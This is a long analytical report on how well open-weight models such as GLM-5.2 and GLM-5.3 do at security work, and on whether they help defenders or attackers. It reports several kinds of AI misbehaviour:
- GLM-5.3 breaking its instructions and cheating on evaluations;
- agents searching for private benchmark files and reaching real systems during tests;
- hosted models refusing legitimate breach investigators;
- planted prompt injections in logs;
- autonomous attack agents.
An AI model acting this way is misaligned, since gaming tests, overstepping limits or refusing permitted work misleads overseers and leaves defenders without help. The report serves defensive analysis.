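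Aleinikov proposes limiting what the model can do. If an analysis agent can only read a copy of the log and write to a report, a planted instruction to delete files or send out passwords will fail because the agent has no tool for either. The agent can still put false statements in the report, so a person should compare important findings with the original records. During rehearsals, the team can plant a few instructions and see whether the model obeys them.

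### What can smaller organisations do?

In the discussion under Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader asked whether a company without a large server could do anything useful, and whether Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model, would be enough. At 4.5 bits each, the model's 27 billion parameters take about 15 GB, which fits on one good gaming graphics card. Nobody in the discussion had tested the model on an attack like this one.

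Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on "4 sparks", meaning four of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. Together they have 512 GB, which is enough for a 4-bit version with little to spare. Their memory is many times slower than a data-centre chip's. They could probably work through a few hundred suspicious records, but a log the size of Hugging Face's might take so long that renting would be better.

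Stronger compression saves more memory. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. NVIDIA's results don't cover compression this strong, and the losses are likely to be much larger than at 4.5 bits.

Specialised models are even smaller. *CyberSecQwen-4B* describes a security model with 4 billion parameters that runs on a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Its developers built it for narrow tasks, such as sorting known vulnerabilities by type and answering structured questions about threats. These tasks are useful in daily work but very different from reconstructing an intrusion.

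For most small companies, the best plan is probably to use ordinary scripts for sorting and searching, keep a small model for sensitive excerpts, and arrange help in advance for anything bigger. That help could be a rented server running GLM-5.2 or a contract with an incident-response firm that already runs such a model. A company that chooses a firm should ask where its logs will go, because sending them to a hosted model would bring back both the refusals and the privacy problem.

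## How good is GLM-5.2 at security work?

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was probably the best open-weight model for security work, roughly level with the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier. It is good at short, well-defined problems but tends to get stuck partway through long attacks. Most outside testers measured how well it finds flaws or attacks systems. Only the company Graphistry measured the kind of investigation that Hugging Face needed.

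### Finding flaws in code

The best-known result comes from Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in software. Its *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) describes a test on insecure direct object references, or IDORs, which are missing permission checks. For example, a customer might open an invoice at a web address ending in 1041, change the number to 1042 and see somebody else's invoice because the program never checked whether the customer was allowed to see it. Such flaws are hard to find automatically because the code contains no dangerous command to search for.

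Semgrep gave each model the code of real open-source applications and compared the model's reports with a list of known IDORs. It ranked the models by F1, a score that combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GLM-5.2 scored 39% in June, at a cost of about $0.17 per real flaw. Semgrep announced that the model had beaten Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which it said scored 32%. That figure isn't in Semgrep's results table and is probably an average, since the table gives Claude Code 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 beat the better Claude setup by only two points.

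Semgrep warned that this was "one task, one dataset, one run", and a lead of two points in one run means very little. In August it ran the benchmark again for Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026), and GLM-5.2 dropped by 12 points:

| Model | F1 in June | F1 in August | Precision in August | Recall in August | Cost per real flaw in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
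| Claude Opus 5 | Not tested | 65.6% | 74.1% | 58.8% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not tested | 48.0% | 78.8% | 34.5% | $0.08 |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 26.8% | 82.6% | 16.0% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | Not tested | 23.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 23.6% | 68.0% | 14.3% | $1.04 |

At the August rates, GLM-5.2 would make about 19 reports on a program with 100 flaws. Sixteen of the reports would be real, and it would miss the other 84 flaws. That is useful for a low-cost first look, but a clean result does not prove that the code is safe.

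Between the two runs, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) tested whether the models were reasoning about the code or just recognising familiar patterns. Each model made five scans of Semgrep's hardest test program, which had 27 known IDORs. GLM-5.2 stopped reporting a flaw once Semgrep had repaired it, and it still reported about 85% of its findings after Semgrep renamed the variables without changing what the code did. GLM-5.2 was therefore mostly responding to the flaws themselves.

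GLM-5.2 was less consistent than the American models, though. An average scan found about four of the 27 flaws, and its five scans together found six. Claude Opus 4.8 also found about four per scan, but nearly the same four each time. All the models missed the same 19 flaws, and Semgrep's own product found only two of those.

GLM-5.2 was worse at finding a second kind of flaw, in which an attacker tricks a server into fetching something it should not. Its five scans together found 5.6% of these flaws, compared with 22% of the IDORs.

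### Investigating an attack

Graphistry, which sells an AI investigation tool called Louie.ai, tested GLM-5.2 on CyBT-CTF, a set of 59 security-investigation tasks. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026), GLM-5.2 solved 28, the best result for an open-weight model and the same as some setups that used hosted models. Louie.ai running Claude Opus solved 35. eWeek does not report what the runs cost.

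Graphistry had an interest in its own product winning, and the seven-task lead on 59 tasks could be partly luck. The result for GLM-5.2 is more convincing, since Graphistry had no obvious reason to favour it. The company told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for a "frontier-like" security experience.

Graphistry also suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai trained it on those models' answers without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

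How an investigation is organised can matter as much as the model. CCC's *Breaking BOTS* (2025), the programme entry for a talk by Graphistry's Leo Meyerovich, describes AI agents competing in Boss of the SOC, a contest to investigate an attack by searching logs. The agents solved most of the contest, which normally takes a full day, in under ten minutes. They used ordinary public models, which Meyerovich's team had taught to plan their steps, revise the plan as they learned more and query the log database.

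### Carrying out a long attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell, reports two kinds of test in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI tested the models on short tasks using 70 problems in areas such as reverse-engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

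AISI tested models on long attacks using simulated company networks. The one it describes in detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and must complete the steps in order. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they could not keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so an attack on a well-protected company would be harder.

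Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found the same weakness in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). The model did best on short technical tasks and was strong at reverse-engineering and cryptographic reasoning. It solved none of the multi-stage attacks, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better on these attacks. GLM-5.2 also solved none of the open-ended research tasks on real targets. Irregular concluded that it roughly matched the other three models in knowledge of the techniques but could not reliably carry its progress from one step to the next.

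### What an attack run costs

AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack run, at the developers' advertised prices, costs about $85 on either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

These prices are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest models even when it was new. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, so its $46 attempt did not complete the attack.

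AISI also made a fairer cost comparison, using short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On this routine work, which GLM-5.2 can do reliably, it cost $6.12 per task, about 60% less than Opus 4.6 at $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual bills may have differed, and a company that rents its own chips pays by the hour instead of by the token.

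### Turning a flaw into an exploit

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that ran the hijacking tests, also measured how well GLM-5.2 builds exploits. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used two main benchmarks:

- **ExploitBench** covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code it likes.
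- **CTF-Archive** has 285 difficult puzzles from a security training site at Arizona State University.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 came last on both ExploitBench and CTF-Archive. The gaps are larger than the margins of error, which are about one point on ExploitBench and three on CTF-Archive. CAISI did not test DeepSeek V4-Pro on ExploitBench, and estimated its CTF-Archive score at 32% from a sample of the puzzles.

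CAISI switched off the American models' separate filters for these tests, so the scores measure what those models can do without the filters. An ordinary customer would have got less out of those models.

### How far behind were open-weight models?

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, based on the age of the hosted models that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched. Its internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

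Other testers came to similar conclusions. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February, and Irregular put it in the same range but called it less reliable. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on security and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Their agreement makes four months a fairly solid estimate for short tasks. The seven-month figure for long attacks rests on fewer tests, and AISI treats it as weaker evidence.

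A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and scored well under half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps.

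### Why there is no single ranking

The models rank differently on different tasks. GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 by 39% to 20% on Semgrep's June test, but GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many of CAISI's puzzles. Opus 4.8 was slightly behind GLM-5.2 at spotting missing permission checks but far ahead at building exploits. Mythos Preview led on ExploitBench but came second to GPT-5.5 on CTF-Archive.

Different security tasks require different skills. To find a missing permission check, a model has to read a lot of code and notice what is absent. Building a browser exploit requires detailed knowledge of how programs use memory. In a long attack, the model has to keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes over thousands of actions. An investigator has to read many records and work out which ones belong together.

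CAISI did combine its results into one score. Its formula gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and sets the chance of success at

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

On the scale CAISI uses in its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves the task about 91% of the time. This is a good way to compare models that attempted different sets of tasks. But each model has only one ability number, so the formula gives the stronger model a better chance on every task. It can't represent a model that is excellent with logs and poor at exploits.

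The tools around a model can matter even more than the model. On Semgrep's June test, GPT-5.5 scored 20% in OpenAI's Codex and 61% in Semgrep's own pipeline. Opus 4.8's score rose from 28% to 53%. Semgrep's pipeline first lists the places where an application accepts requests and then points the model at them, so the model doesn't have to find them itself. Semgrep has an interest in this result because it sells the pipeline, but the size of the improvement is hard to dismiss.

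The Chinese company Tencent found a similar effect on CyberGym, the benchmark whose private files OpenAI's agents searched for at Hugging Face. According to Cornelißen, CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on real past flaws in 188 software projects. For each task, the model has to write an input that triggers a flaw it has been told about.

Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 68.7% for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.0% for the same model in Tencent's own system, which divides the work between a manager and specialised agents. Tencent then replaced GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 and scored 84.8%. Switching from Claude Code to Tencent's system added about 15 points, while switching to the new model added less than one.

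### What do the tests mean for the Hugging Face case?

None of these testers gave GLM-5.2 a log like Hugging Face's. Graphistry's test came closest, and GLM-5.2 solved just under half of the tasks in it. This suggests the model is a useful assistant whose work needs checking.

Decoding the payloads probably suited the model, since both AISI and Irregular included reverse-engineering and cryptography among the short tasks that GLM-5.2 handled well.

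GLM-5.2's trouble with long attacks probably mattered less. An attacker who fails at step 11 cannot go on to step 12, but an investigator stuck on one group of log entries can move on to the next, as Hugging Face's analysis agents presumably did. Combining the groups into one account of the attack was harder, but the model had Hugging Face's staff to help.

Semgrep's audit is more worrying for anyone listing stolen credentials. If GLM-5.2 is as inconsistent with logs as it is with code, a single pass will miss some credentials that a second pass would find. A team can run it several times and merge the lists, which costs little extra if the team already runs the model on its own machines. Repeated runs won't find the items a model misses every time, which were the majority in Semgrep's test.

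Research on other models also gives reason for caution. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from system logs, with four common incident-response tasks, such as sorting alerts and finding the ways an intruder has left to get back in. The models had mixed results and raised many false alarms, and larger models were not always better.

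### GLM-5.3 and the 2,400 flaws

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2, in August but held back the parameters for two weeks. The company wanted to test the model's safety first because the model had become so much better at finding and exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, but the company wrote that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

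In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. SiliconANGLE reported that it also beat Claude Mythos 5 there but lost to it on two other security benchmarks. The CyberGym result is less impressive given that Tencent had already reached 84.8% in July using GLM-5.2 with better tools.

GLM-5.3's progress at building exploits is more important. Z.ai says the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks, and only GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did better on ExploitBench in the company's comparison. If the 21.4% that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 also doubled, GLM-5.3 would be roughly level with GPT-5.5 and still behind Mythos Preview. This estimate is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the benchmark differently.

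Z.ai also said it had used the model to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) adds that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity. They included flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and some were about 40 years old.

Finding real flaws in widely used software is better evidence of practical skill than finding known ones in a benchmark. But the total is Z.ai's own count, and it depends heavily on how much code the company scanned and how much computing it used. About 18% of GLM-5.3's reports on Semgrep's August test were false alarms. At that rate, roughly 450 of the 2,436 reports would be wrong, unless Z.ai had already removed the false alarms. For comparison, Anthropic says its trusted partners have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview,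 a count that also depends on effort.

Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a big step up. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for security. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close to the older Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

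Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models, so a warning about a freely available rival serves its interests. But it also had to admit that the rival had nearly caught up on exploits with Mythos Preview, which it had considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August, less than five months later. That is within the gap AISI had measured.

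*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 30 October 2026) reported that Irregular also found GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. In separate evaluations, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and got some answers by cheating. Z.ai had already seen more of this behaviour in GLM-5.2 than in GLM-5.1. It matters to an investigator because a model that takes shortcuts may also reach wrong answers that way.

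GLM-5.3 did not improve on every test. On Semgrep's August test, it scored three points below GLM-5.2, though Semgrep thought the difference might be noise. Claude Opus 5 found more than four times as many of the flaws as GLM-5.3, at about three times the cost per flaw.

In June, Z.ai's founder Jie Tang said the company would probably have an open-weight model to rival Fable by the end of the year. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on CyberGym but lost to it on ExploitBench, so he was partly right about Fable 5, the version that existed when he spoke. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. In December 2026, a team that wanted the strongest security model would still choose a hosted one, if the provider allowed the team to use it for security work.

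## Do freely downloadable models help defenders more than attackers?

Freely downloadable models have probably not helped defenders more than attackers so far. By December 2026, security agencies in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands were warning about AI agents that break into systems, many of them running on cheap open-weight models. The evidence of large benefits to defenders came mostly from a few companies. The Hugging Face breach supports the narrower point that restrictions on hosted models can hinder defenders while they are responding to a breach.

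### The argument from the breach

In its disclosure, Hugging Face described an "asymmetry problem". The attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while guardrails blocked the company's own investigators. The general argument that people drew from this goes as follows:

1. Attackers can get capable models without restrictions.
2. Hosted models refuse some legitimate defenders.
3. Restrictions on hosted models therefore burden defenders more than attackers.

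Hugging Face's Clem Delangue wrote on X that "secrecy is not the answer" and that defenders everywhere needed more powerful models, "especially open ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, made a narrower argument in the Reuters story that AsiaOne published. He said restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage", and he expected the gap to widen as open-weight models improve.

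Olejnik criticised lopsided restrictions. Delangue also proposed more open models as a remedy, but that doesn't follow from the argument. Someone could accept all three statements and conclude instead that providers should get better at recognising defenders.

This argument is also an awkward one for supporting new releases, since attackers can get capable models without restrictions partly because companies publish them. Attackers' access to these models may be a good reason to loosen the restrictions on hosted models, but it is a poor reason to publish more.

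Attackers can download open-weight models, but they also have other ways to get AI models. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that underground marketplaces were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) covers Amazon's November finding that several groups linked to China were stealing the keys that customers use to reach AI models, and paying for the search for more keys with ones they had already stolen. These routes would still exist if nobody released another open-weight model, although a provider can cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft.

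The weak word in July was "capable", because GLM-5.2 tended to stall partway through long attacks. The word fits GLM-5.3 much better.

Hugging Face's experience shows that hosted models refuse some defenders. Trusted access programmes reduce the problem for companies that have joined one, but they don't remove it.

The conclusion is harder to establish, because it depends on how easily each side can switch to another model. In the earlier example, with 99 defenders for every attacker, blocking everyone made sense only if helping one attacker did more than 99 times as much harm as helping one defender did good. Now suppose that anyone the provider blocks can fall back on an open-weight model. Defenders recover a share d of the help they wanted, and attackers recover a share a. The block then costs each defender only 1 − d of the benefit and prevents only 1 − a of the harm, so the threshold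 becomes

99 × (1 − d) / (1 − a).

If attackers recover 90% and defenders 50%, the threshold rises to 495, and the block is much harder to justify. If the shares are reversed, it falls to about 20, and if both sides recover half, it stays at 99. So restrictions favour attackers if attackers find it easier than defenders do to switch to an open-weight model, but the existence of a good one doesn't by itself show this.

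Freely downloadable models will often help attackers more, because attackers can spend weeks setting one up before they choose a target, while most companies start looking for one after a break-in. Hugging Face was unusual among victims in having the hardware and staff to switch to GLM-5.2 within days. A hospital or a small software company would be a better example of a defender that restrictions leave without a usable model.

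### Why the breach is an odd example

The July attack came from OpenAI's own closed models, running with reduced safeguards, rather than from criminals using a downloaded model. Hugging Face did not know this when it wrote about the asymmetry between attackers and defenders.

The breach is good evidence that hosted models refuse defenders' requests. It isn't evidence that criminals can get unrestricted models, because no criminal could have bought or downloaded the research model behind most of the activity. An attacker running GLM-5.2 on a few rented chips would also have far less computing power than OpenAI's agents had.

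Other developers had accidents like OpenAI's. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Neither stricter guardrails on public products nor a ban on open-weight releases would have prevented these accidents. The accidents are a reason for developers to isolate their tests better.

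### The case against releasing capable models

A company that hosts a model can log what its users do, ban them and warn their victims. It can also repair its guardrails, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copied the files. Users can remove the model's refusals, and the maker cannot make them install a correction.

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, Axios reported. It defended the release by arguing that an open world needs "an open shield" as well as open attack surfaces, and offered to use a GLM model to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs.

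Withdrawing a program does little once people have copied it, as happened with Artex, a hacking program that a developer published on GitHub in the summer of 2026. On 8 October the developer closed the project and said it had been meant for learning, research and authorised testing. By then people had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026), and versions were circulating under other names. Artex directs AI models and is not a model itself, but a company that tried to recall a model's parameters would face the same difficulty.

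Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in June that an attacker running GLM-5.2 locally can "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender". He is right about providers but overstates the problem for defenders, who can still see what an attacker does on their own networks. However, neither group can read the attacker's requests to the model, which might reveal the next target.

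Monitoring has stopped real attacks. Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which the attackers had built software around its model to chain the stages of an attack. But a provider can see misuse only of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Attackers have more reason to switch as a provider's monitoring improves.

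Use of an open-weight model can sometimes be monitored, because many people use one through a company that hosts it. Such a company could log requests and ban attackers as Anthropic does, but it might not. The Dutch cybersecurity agency got a version of GLM-5.3 without its safety restrictions through an outside AI provider for a test.

### Saxe's case for wide adoption

About a week after GLM-5.2 came out, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made the case against the model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* and proposed a remedy similar to Delangue's.

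Saxe argues that until June, an attacker who wanted a strong AI agent had to use a hosted one. Fake accounts and clever prompts might get past the guardrails, but the provider kept a record. If the provider later discovered the misuse, defenders could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk deterred many attackers.

He thought GLM-5.2 removed it because the model was the first open-weight one that people widely accepted as able to carry out long tasks by itself. A criminal group could run it on eight H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere", and compressed versions would need even less hardware. He expected a black market for such models, with some sellers offering access and others the software to direct them. He thought criminals would use them for scams and fraud as well as break-ins.

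Saxe complains that most defenders, meanwhile, could not use Anthropic's Mythos, which ran on private servers where staff watched for misuse around the clock. He thinks powerful models should reach security teams and the companies that make security products, even if some attackers get access to hosted models too. He argues that only AI's gains in efficiency give defenders a real chance to fix their backlog of old weaknesses.

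In his essay, Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 helps attackers a great deal, but since nobody can take it back, he wants defenders to adopt AI faster than attackers do. His argument is stronger than one that treats open-weight models as harmless, because it doesn't depend on GLM-5.2 being good for security. But it only covers what to do after a release, so it isn't a reason for Z.ai to publish the next model.

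He probably overrated GLM-5.2. He wrote that nothing could now stop attackers from carrying out long security tasks at the level of Claude Code, but tests by AISI and Irregular found that the model's main weakness was long attacks. He may also have overrated how much attackers fear being logged, given the trade in stolen keys that Amazon found in November.

### What attackers have actually done

The earliest evidence about GLM-5.2 consists of forum discussions and analysts' comments. On 25 June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get the model to help with hacking. Roye Bass, an analyst at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, said criminals who used to buy malicious models could now build their own from GLM-5.2 and use them for phishing emails and fraud scripts. Baker added that many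 of the AI-generated exploits researchers had seen in real use were not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

On 12 August the Israeli security company Dream published research on a more serious case, an attack against Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* called it the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government target. The operator had built the attack system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that it could run up to eight agents in parallel. The attack reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government technology suppliers and a government email system. The 1,395 files Dream recovered from the operation showed that the system gave separate agents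 different targets and techniques.

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack a day later without blaming any state. Dream's evidence about the attackers is thin, since it rests on signs that the operator wrote in Chinese. Accounts differ on how independent the agents were. CyberScoop's headline uses the term "near-autonomous", while SecureWorld's article is titled *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. CyberScoop reports that the attackers used "open-source" models, but SecurityBrief Asia refers to "public AI models", which could include hosted ones. The role of the free agent software is clearer than that of any particular model.

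Much more evidence emerged in the autumn, most of it about Artex. A user describes a goal in ordinary words, and Artex uses AI agents to turn it into commands and run them. It can use almost any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and GLM. On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state hackers were using Artex against governments and dozens of important industries. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

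The FBI had also examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models were the clear favourite because they were capable, fairly cheap and had no obvious guardrails. This is the best evidence available on which models attackers choose, and it only partly supports Saxe, because attackers did take up open-weight models but GLM-5.2 was not their main choice. Greig's account of the alert does not separate models that attackers ran themselves from models they used through a provider, and only use through a provider can be monitored.

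On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Illegal resellers sell access to somebody else's hosted models, so the agency was blaming both downloadable and hosted models. It also found that the attackers were using no new weaknesses, that their agents were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

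Three days later the Dutch agency, also called the NCSC, published a laboratory test of Artex with the uncensored version of GLM-5.3. The agents took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program companies use to store their code, in about 35 minutes and for roughly €2. According to YAC News, however, the release had publicly known flaws, Artex struggled to identify which version it was attacking, and the 35 minutes were counted only from when the version number was known. The agency tested just two targets, both isolated from the internet, and called the results of real attacks mixed.

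The Dutch agency nevertheless wrote that attackers already use such tools in most current incidents. On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from Artex to automated attacks in general. A day later, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) covered a New York Times report in which officials tied Artex to breaches at the CIA and the FBI.

There is probably more misuse than these cases suggest. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) notes that AI assistance often leaves no trace in a victim's records. In one case, Sophos could prove that attackers had used AI only because they had left their development software on a device the company could examine.

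It is much harder to say how much of the rise open-weight models caused. The rise began in September, shortly after both Artex and GLM-5.3 became available, but stolen access to hosted models was also spreading. The British and Dutch findings suggest that free hacking programs were at least as important as the models they ran on.

### What decides the balance?

Much depends on how quickly organisations fix their flaws. A model that finds a flaw helps the defender if the fix comes before the attack, and otherwise helps the attacker. The time available is short. Sophos describes one flaw that attackers exploited within 24 hours of someone publishing a demonstration, and another that they exploited within 36 hours.

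Software makers have responded quickly. The head of the UK's NCSC said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. That fits the agency's warning three weeks later, which described attackers using familiar weaknesses that their victims had not dealt with.

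A fix protects only the organisations that install it. If a company installs updates once a month and attackers need a day to build an exploit, it can be exposed for about four weeks at a time, however quickly the software maker released the fix. Simple precautions help in the meantime. In August, UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) described an agent that chose its own targets after a single human prompt. The agent got stuck on several servers because a risky login setting was off, and went looking for easier ones.

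Some of the imbalance would remain even if everyone had the same model. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the UK's NCSC, argued in September that AI suits attackers better than defenders because an attacking agent can tell whether an exploit worked and try again if it didn't. Defenders often cannot tell whether a measure has worked, and they act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can do as much damage as an intruder. He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action.

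People can take hours to respond to an alert. On 21 September an intruder who was probably using Artex broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security holes. The intruder used two previously unknown flaws, an exception to the British finding that attackers use old weaknesses. The group's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but more than seven hours passed before a volunteer looked at it. A better language model would not have helped much during those hours unless it had permission to act.

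The FBI now wants basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. This conflicts with Chismon's view less than it seems to, since he also wants defenders to judge an action partly by whether they can reverse it, and a company can issue a new credential in minutes.

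Forensic analysis avoids most of the problem Chismon describes. An agent that reads a copy of a log cannot break a live system, and investigators can check many of its findings. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for a task where AI helps defenders a lot at little risk, so its success doesn't show that defenders would gain as much on other tasks.

Hardware costs also tend to favour attackers. An attacker who rents eight chips for five days at $4,800, the lower estimate given earlier, and uses them against 100 companies spends $48 per target. If the attacker gets into ten of them and each rents its own server at the same price to investigate, the victims pay $48,000 in total. For most victims, though, having someone who can set up the server that day matters more than the money.

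Attackers don't need their own chips, because they can pay per request, as the Dutch researchers did, or use a stolen account. A victim has more reason to run the model on its own machines, because its logs contain its passwords.

How far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones also matters. If hosted models find a flaw six months before a downloadable model can, defenders have six months to fix it. On 1 December the UK's NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install fixes within hours. If open-weight models still trail by four to seven months, a downloadable model could match that result between about April and July 2027, though a jump this sudden could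 widen the gap.

This lead is the best reason to restrict the strongest models. Delangue and Saxe's best point is that defenders benefit from the extra months only if they can use the hosted models during that time. They lose part of that benefit when a filter stops a model from analysing an attack log.

### What evidence would settle it?

The most useful evidence would come from attackers' own servers, some of which the FBI has already examined. If investigators published which models attackers used each month, and whether they ran them privately, researchers could see how attacks changed after the release of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. A rapid move to the new model, followed by more successful break-ins, would strengthen the case for holding such models back. So would successful attacks on well-maintained systems that earlier models could not break into.

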